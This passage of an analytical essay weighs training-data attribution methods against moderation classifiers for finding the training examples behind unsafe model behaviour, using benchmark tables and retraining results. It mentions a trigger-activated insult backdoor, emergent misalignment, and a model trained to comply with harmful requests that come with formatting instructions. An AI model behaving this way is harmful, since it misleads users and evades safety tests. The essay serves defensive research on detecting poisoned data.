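With LoRA, which trains only a few million parameters, LESS is nearly as fast as RepT on the small model and slightly faster on the large one. The paper's claim that RepT is fastest in every configuration is therefore not quite right. RepT is much faster only when the developer has trained all the parameters.

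Faster approximations of the inverse Hessian exist, but they don't always rank training examples usefully. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, reports that DataInf is markedly faster than EKFAC. In the RepT paper's tests, DataInf took half as long as ordinary influence functions, but only 2.8% of its top 250 examples were harmful, which is worse than picking at random. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* trains an encoder specifically for attribution to try to get better results from representations that take little compute, but training the encoder takes additional compute.

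The developer also has to train the model twice. Training, computing gradients and retraining together take about three times as much compute as a single training run, if each run makes one pass through the data. LARF avoids the first run because it scores the data with the original model.

These costs are small for fine-tuning but not for pretraining. Training the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on 10 trillion tokens costs about $6.3 million. Computing gradients for the whole corpus would cost about the same, and computing hidden states would cost about $2.1 million. Screening the corpus with an 8-billion-parameter guard model would cost $240,000. If documents average 1,000 tokens, projected gradients for all 10 billion documents would fill about 330 terabytes. Retraining would cost another $6.3 million. A developer could search only a sample of the corpus or documents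 already selected by a cheaper filter, but would miss any documents outside that selection that contributed to the unsafe behavior.

Once the developer has stored the gradients or hidden states, investigating another harm takes little compute. The developer only has to compute the new target's representation and compare it with the stored one for each training example. For 50,000 examples with 8,192 numbers each, the comparisons take less than a billion operations. The stored gradients describe one version of the model, however, and become less accurate as further training changes it.

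### What a developer needs besides computing power

Attribution requires the model's weights, because it uses gradients and hidden states computed with them. A company that uses a chatbot through a paid service usually sees only its answers. Attribution also requires the training data, which most developers of open-weight models don't publish. OLMo is popular for this research because its developers release both. A moderation classifier needs neither and can screen data for a model that hasn't been trained yet.

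Most attribution methods also need an example of the bad behaviour. A model with the "TY" backdoor produces insults only when a prompt contains the trigger, so a developer who never types the trigger has no insult to trace back to the training data. If the target set consists of phishing emails, the search favours training examples that teach phishing and may miss those that teach the model to give dangerous medical advice.

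## Attribution and classifiers tested on the same data

Researchers usually compare attribution with moderation classifiers by hiding a few unsafe examples in a large harmless training set. Each method ranks all the examples, and the researchers compute the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for each ranking. Some researchers then remove the top-ranked examples, retrain the model and count how often it still gives harmful answers. The two measurements can disagree because some harmless-looking examples damage the model's safety more than some unsafe ones do.

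### Pan and colleagues' test

Pan and colleagues built two training sets of about 41,600 examples each. One included 97 unsafe examples from ToxicChat, and the other included 65 from XSTest-Response, a set of answers to prompts that are dangerous or only sound dangerous. The table gives the AUPRC of their attribution method, DABUF, and of the guard model WildGuard.

| Source of the unsafe examples | DABUF | WildGuard |
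|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.520 | 0.445 |
| XSTest-Response | 0.741 | 0.859 |

A random ranking would score about 0.002, so both methods find unsafe examples far better than chance. Each method outscores the other in one comparison. WildGuard's lead on XSTest-Response may be partly because its developers created that dataset, as guard models tend to do best on their own developers' data.

DABUF also had an advantage over WildGuard, because its target set came from Llama Guard 3's flags after people had removed the false positives. The comparison is therefore between WildGuard alone and Llama Guard 3 combined with human review and attribution. A fairer comparison would have a person check WildGuard's top few hundred results.

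Pan and colleagues then retrained models without the flagged examples, and the models were safer when attribution had done the flagging than when competing methods had. However, they measured safety on only 20 to 30 prompts, so a single prompt changes the score by three to five percentage points. The paper also says 0.025% of the data is unsafe, which would be about ten examples, but the counts work out to 0.23% for ToxicChat and 0.16% for XSTest-Response.

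Their test of gender bias shows that a poor filter can be worse than none. When they removed the examples that an embedding method had flagged, the gender gap in one model widened. One possible reason is that embeddings place a text that contradicts a stereotype close to one that repeats it, so the method may remove some examples that were limiting the bias.

The revised paper, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, makes the stronger claim in its abstract that the newer method, DRA, outperforms the best existing methods, most of them based on moderation classifiers, on both jailbreaks and gender bias. DRA's treatment of neutral tokens should help with long answers but may not with refusals, whose most dangerous words also appear in the unsafe examples.

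### Adding refusals to the data

Developers routinely train models on harmful requests followed by refusals. *DATE-LM*, the benchmark for attribution methods, tests what happens when a training set includes such examples. Its results are less favourable than those in Pan and colleagues' paper, even though the two papers share two authors, including Pan.

The benchmark starts with 10,000 harmless conversations from UltraChat and adds fewer than 100 unsafe examples from ToxicChat, XSTest-Response or JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. A harder version also includes 66 to 121 refusal examples. The table shows the AUPRC averaged over the three sources. The model in brackets supplied the hidden states or gradients.

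| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.269 | 0.253 |
| Hidden states (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Hidden states (Llama 3.2 1B) | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| LESS (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| LESS (Pythia 1B) | 0.704 | 0.515 |

Comparing hidden states in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gives a nearly perfect ranking in the easier version, but its score drops by 40 points in the harder one, while WildGuard's drops by one point. The larger Llama model also loses its whole advantage over the smaller one, so using a larger model does not seem to solve the problem.

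The score of 0.989 probably overstates how well hidden states detect harm. All the harmless conversations come from UltraChat and all the unsafe ones from another collection, so a method can score well by recognising that collection's style. The method also receives 10 to 30 unsafe examples from that collection as its target set, whereas the guard models receive none. On JailbreakBench, LESS and several other gradient methods scored 1.000 with the smaller models, which *DATE-LM* attributes to the data's highly structured format.

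An example with invented numbers shows how refusals distort the ranking. Suppose a hidden state has two components, one for how dangerous the request is and one for how fully the answer complies. The target set averages (3, 1).

| Training example | Hidden state | Similarity to the target set |
|---|---|---|
| Help with an unusual kind of fraud | (1, 2) | 0.71 |
| Refusal to help build a bomb | (3, −1) | 0.80 |
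| Recipe for soup | (0, 1) | 0.32 |

The method correctly ranks the fraud example first when the refusal is absent, but it ranks the refusal first when both are present, because the request dominates the comparison. A developer who removes only the top-ranked example would then delete the one that teaches the model to refuse and keep the one that teaches it fraud.

A guard model is less likely to make this mistake because its training data included refusals. WildGuard's training examples were labelled for whether the chatbot refused, and Llama Guard's included both compliant answers and refusals. The benchmark gives attribution methods examples of what to look for but none of what to ignore.

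LARF, which Li and colleagues developed for harmless-looking data, does use both. It subtracts an example's similarity to refusals from its similarity to compliant answers. If the average refusal in the example above is (3, −1), the bomb refusal scores 0.80 − 1.00 = −0.20 and the fraud example scores 0.71 − 0.14 = 0.57, so the fraud example correctly ranks higher. *DATE-LM* did not test LARF, so this remedy is plausible but unproven on its data.

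### How much of the ranking survives

The averages hide large differences between the three sources. A useful baseline is a method that separates UltraChat perfectly from everything else but can't tell unsafe examples from refusals. Its score would be about the share of unsafe examples among the unsafe examples and refusals combined, which for ToxicChat is 97 / (97 + 66), or 0.60.

| | ToxicChat | XSTest-Response | JailbreakBench |
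|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe examples | 97 | 66 | 70 |
| Refusal examples | 66 | 121 | 100 |
| Method that can't tell them apart | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Hidden states (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| LESS (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| WildGuard | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

On ToxicChat, hidden states still score higher than WildGuard, but their score is what a method that can't recognise refusals would get. WildGuard's lower score has a different cause, since it scored only 0.56 before anyone added refusals. ToxicChat's annotators evidently defined toxicity differently from WildGuard's developers. A developer with a few examples labelled by the annotators' definition has an advantage over one with a ready-made guard model, provided that refusals aren't mixed in.

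LESS scores 0.11 on JailbreakBench. A ranking that put all 100 refusals ahead of every unsafe example would still score about 0.25, so LESS must also have ranked many ordinary conversations above the unsafe examples. On XSTest-Response, adding the refusals raised its score from 0.62 to 0.74, even though it should have made the task harder. Such swings suggest that gradient rankings depend heavily on the model and training run.

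GradSafe, which also uses gradients, has identical scores in both versions on all three sources. That is surprising because it uses only the prompt, so it should confuse refusals with compliance more than most methods do. The scores for the harder version may repeat those for the easier one.

Whether these results count against attribution depends partly on the definition of attribution. *DATE-LM* treats similarity of hidden states as a baseline, not as attribution, because it doesn't estimate how a training example affects the model. Pan and colleagues' revised paper counts it as attribution. Under *DATE-LM*'s narrower definition, no attribution method in the benchmark matches WildGuard or Llama Guard 3 on average, even without refusals.

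### Tracing an answer the model actually gave

The benchmark's main results use labelled unsafe examples as targets instead of a model's own answers, because real outputs worked badly. With harmful answers from the smallest model, Pythia, as targets, the AUPRC of LESS fell from 0.724 to 0.006 on XSTest-Response and from 1.000 to 0.002 on JailbreakBench. A random ranking would score about 0.007 on either dataset.

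Answers from a larger model might work better, and RepT did trace the outputs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to planted examples. But a developer who relies on LESS can't assume that one bad answer will be enough to find the training examples that caused it. The alternative is to collect verified unsafe examples of the same kind, which requires some of the labelling that attribution was meant to avoid, although a few dozen examples are still far fewer than a guard model needs.

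### What happens after retraining

Retraining is a more relevant test of attribution than detection scores, which only measure agreement with the labels. In the version without refusals, *DATE-LM* removed each method's 30 top-ranked examples and retrained three models. GPT-4o then rated their answers to harmful prompts from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with the worst rating, averaged here over the three sources of unsafe data.

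| Training data | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 41% | 46% | 62% |
| WildGuard's top 30 removed | 45% | 44% | 57% |
| Hidden states' top 30 removed | 38% | 42% | 61% |
| LESS's top 30 removed | 35% | 37% | 50% |
| All unsafe examples removed | 33% | 37% | 50% |

LESS did best by a wide margin, leading on all nine combinations of model and source. Removing the 30 examples it selected helped almost as much as removing all 66 to 97 unsafe ones. WildGuard was the more accurate detector on average, so most of the examples it removed were probably unsafe, yet the models hardly improved. This is the best evidence in the benchmark for Pan and colleagues' original objection that a classifier doesn't measure how an example affects a model.

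The evidence is limited, though. The percentages are consistent with a test of 30 prompts for two of the sources and 10 for XSTest-Response, each answered five times. The target sets are the same sizes. If the same prompts were in both the target sets and the test, LESS chose the examples that mattered for the test itself, while WildGuard was given no information about the test.

Some results are hard to explain as effects of filtering. On ToxicChat, Llama 3.1 8B gave the worst answers less often after LESS removed 30 examples (22.7%) than after every unsafe example was removed (32.0%). On JailbreakBench, Pythia gave them more often after LESS filtered the data (42.0%) than with the unsafe examples left in (38.7%). Differences of this size can evidently arise by chance.

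The benchmark's retraining test also avoids the problem that hurt attribution most, which is refusals in the training set. If the set contained refusals, some could be among the 30 examples that LESS removes, and removing them might make the model less safe.

### False facts

Moderation classifiers are of little use when the harm is a wrong answer in ordinary language. In another part of *DATE-LM*, the researchers corrupted half of the training examples about 20 subjects. For instance, they replaced Italy with Canada, so the model learned that caciocavallo cheese came from Canada. They then looked for the corrupted examples behind the model's false answers.

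They removed the ten examples each method ranked highest for each subject, retrained the models and repeated questions that had previously produced the false answer every time. For Llama 3.1 8B, removing the examples found by keyword search reduced the rate of false answers to 27%, compared with 20% for hidden states and 1% for cosine similarity between gradients. LESS reduced it only to 23%, and the dot product of gradients did worse than keyword search. Cosine similarity also had an advantage in the smaller models, though a smaller one.

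These results matter for data such as the subtly wrong car advice that caused emergent misalignment, because attribution can find such an example once somebody notices a false answer. But the results depend heavily on the choice of formula, and planted errors with a single replacement word are tidier than the mistakes in a real training set.

### A behaviour that nobody planted

Goodfire's study of OLMo 2 is closer to what a developer would face. Direct preference optimisation on 378,341 pairs of answers taught the model to comply with harmful requests that came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". It still refused the same requests without the instruction, so an ordinary safety test could easily miss the behaviour.

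An automated rating system was partly the cause. OLMo 2's developers sampled answers from 20 language models, had GPT-4o rate them, and used the highest-rated answer as the accepted one in each pair. In the pairs that ranked highest for this behaviour, the accepted answer often complied with a harmful or explicit request that the rejected answer refused. According to Goodfire's summaries, the top five pairs include crude sexual stories and a poem mocking a public figure's appearance.

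Goodfire compared three ways of ranking the pairs. The probe picks out pairs whose accepted and rejected answers differ inside the model in the same direction as the harmful and harmless answers to 150 test requests. LESS compares gradients, using the same 150 requests. The third method uses the difference between GPT-5-mini's toxicity ratings of the two answers, which makes it a kind of content classifier. The table gives the share of harmful answers to 120 real user prompts, each answered 100 times. Without any intervention, the share was 7.6%.

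| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| LESS | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Probe | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The probe reduced the behaviour by 63%, the largest reduction from removing pairs, but this required discarding 8% of the data. GPT-5-mini's content-based ranking reduced it by 54% after discarding less than 1%, so a developer who wants to lose as little data as possible would choose that ranking.

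The random rows show roughly how much the results vary between training runs. Removing different numbers of random pairs gave rates from 6.7% to 8.2%, a wider range than the reported confidence intervals suggest, because those intervals only reflect the choice of prompts. The best results from the probe, LESS and GPT-5-mini differ by less than the width of that range. Swapping the labels of random pairs also lowered the rate, to 5.0%, so the probe's choice of pairs explains only part of the 78% reduction from swapping the pairs it chose. Every swap of 30,000 pairs lowered the model's score on a mathematics test, from 72.5% to between 68% and 69.4%.

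Goodfire suggests that LESS got worse at 30,000 pairs because gradients become unreliable when examples differ a lot from the target, while activations still capture the meaning. The explanation is reasonable, but one retrained model per setting isn't enough to test it.

### Whether the probe is cheaper

Goodfire puts the cost of ranking all the pairs at about $30 once the probe exists, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for GPT-5-mini. To find the 150 requests for the probe, the researchers generated 8,000 prompts and collected 100 answers to each prompt from each of two versions of OLMo 2, with and without a formatting instruction. GPT-5-mini then rated all 3.2 million answers. At the price per answer implied by its $500 ranking of the training data, these ratings would cost about $2,000, more than any of the rankings.

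LESS used the same 150 requests, so this expense doesn't favour either attribution method. GPT-5-mini ranked the pairs without them, so the content-based approach is the cheapest of the three for a developer starting from nothing. A smaller search would probably have been enough to build a probe, and the developer could reuse the probe after changing the dataset.

The comparison also lacks a guard model. If each of the roughly 757,000 accepted and rejected answers were 1,000 tokens long including its prompt, an 8-billion-parameter guard model could score them all in about 8 GPU hours, for around $20. Since the harmful pairs are recognisable from their text, such a model might have found many of them.

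### Finding the source instead of the example

Some of the 20 models that wrote the answers contributed more to the problem than others. Goodfire calculated how often each model's accepted answers appeared among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs, then removed everything from the four models with the highest shares. The harmful rate fell to 2.3% with the probe's ranking. It fell to 1.2% with a variant that compares each pair with the most similar of the 150 requests instead of with their average. That reduction, about 85%, was the largest in the study. The mathematics score did not fall.

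GPT-5-mini's ranking also worked, reducing the rate to 3.0%. Attribution can identify a bad supplier without ranking individual examples very accurately, because errors on single examples partly average out. A developer can then drop or recheck that supplier's answers.

Goodfire also tried to find unwanted behaviour without specifying it in advance. It compared random user prompts with random training pairs and grouped those that matched. One group linked greetings to longer replies, another linked prompts to bold headings, and a third linked harmful requests to pairs that rewarded compliance. A person still had to read the groups and recognise the dangerous one. Goodfire does not claim that this method alone would have revealed the effect of formatting instructions.

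The study covers one family of models and one harmful behaviour, since few other developers publish what such a test requires.

### Searching for a trait

An operator may want to know which training examples make a model malicious or flattering in general, rather than which ones led to a particular answer. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) developed a way to represent such traits as directions in a model's activations. They found that the position of training data along a direction correlates strongly with how much a model shows the trait after fine-tuning. The measurement uses the original model, so a developer can make it before paying for fine-tuning.

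The method compares each training answer with the answer the model would already have given, and measures how far the difference points towards the trait. The comparison matters because an example can express a trait strongly without teaching the model anything new. A version that needs less compute scores the training answer alone.

Kowal and colleagues show mathematically that both versions are rough approximations of their own method, Concept Influence, which calculates how training on an example would affect the trait. They compared all three with ordinary influence functions on data that causes emergent misalignment. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mathematical errors. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset. For each method, they then removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained the model and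 had a language model rate how "evil" the retrained model's answers were.

Concept Influence reduced the trait most on all four datasets. The faster methods were often about as good as influence functions and needed much less time to rank 1,000 examples:

| Method | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Persona vectors, with comparison | 142 |
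| Persona vectors, training answer only | 57 |

At these speeds, ranking 50,000 examples would take about 16 hours with Concept Influence and 48 minutes with the fastest method. According to Kowal and colleagues, the slower methods work better when the training data is very different from the situations in which the trait appears. Insecure code is one example, because a program with a security flaw need not obviously resemble malicious conversation.

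The results on code also show that examples with the same label can have very different effects. Training on the full dataset gave an "evil" score of about 1%, but training only on its most influential part gave about 10%. A classifier that correctly labelled every insecure program would still not identify the ones that raise this score most. However, a score of 1% leaves little for any filter to improve, so the code dataset is a better test of how well a method ranks examples than of how much safer it makes a model.

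Influence functions sometimes matched training texts on incidental words. For one test answer about violent revenge, they identified groups of training texts about legal terms and tax relief, which the prompt mentioned. Concept Influence identified texts about oppression, criminality and conspiracy theories. This supports the idea that a general direction is a better target than a single answer, but it is only one example.

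This test compares only attribution methods, so it can't show whether attribution beats a moderation classifier. The bad examples were also easier to find than in the tests above, because they made up half of the data, compared with less than 1% in the tests by Pan and colleagues and in *DATE-LM*.

### Attribution against random choice

Kowal and colleagues also tried their methods on OpenAssistant, a real dataset of conversations for teaching models to follow instructions. Training on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38% to 67% but made about 2% more of its answers harmful. The fastest persona-vector method selected the safest 5% of the data. A model trained on that 5% followed instructions as well as one trained on the full dataset and had a considerably lower "evil" score.

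*DATE-LM* used attribution to choose the most useful 10,000 of 200,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, then tested the model on general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. Random selection is often hard to beat. A model may need only a few good conversations to learn to follow instructions, so a random 5% of the examples might preserve much of the same ability.

| Selection | Knowledge | Mathematics | Reasoning | Computing, relative to random |
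|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three runs | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 1× |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 11× |
| Hidden states | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 6× |
| Hidden states, weighted average over all tokens | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6× |

LESS did slightly worse than random selection on all three tests and used eleven times as much compute. In a similar experiment on pretraining data, selecting data by comparing gradients raised the average score from 49.8 to 50.3. A classifier that rates the educational value of web pages raised it to 50.6 and used 7% more compute than random selection.

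These experiments concern useful data, and unsafe examples may be easier to identify because they are rare and unusual. However, Kowal and colleagues cite earlier work in which examples with large influence scores had almost no effect on a language model's behaviour. A high score is therefore a reason to test whether an example caused the behaviour, by removing it, retraining, and comparing the result with that of a random removal of the same size.
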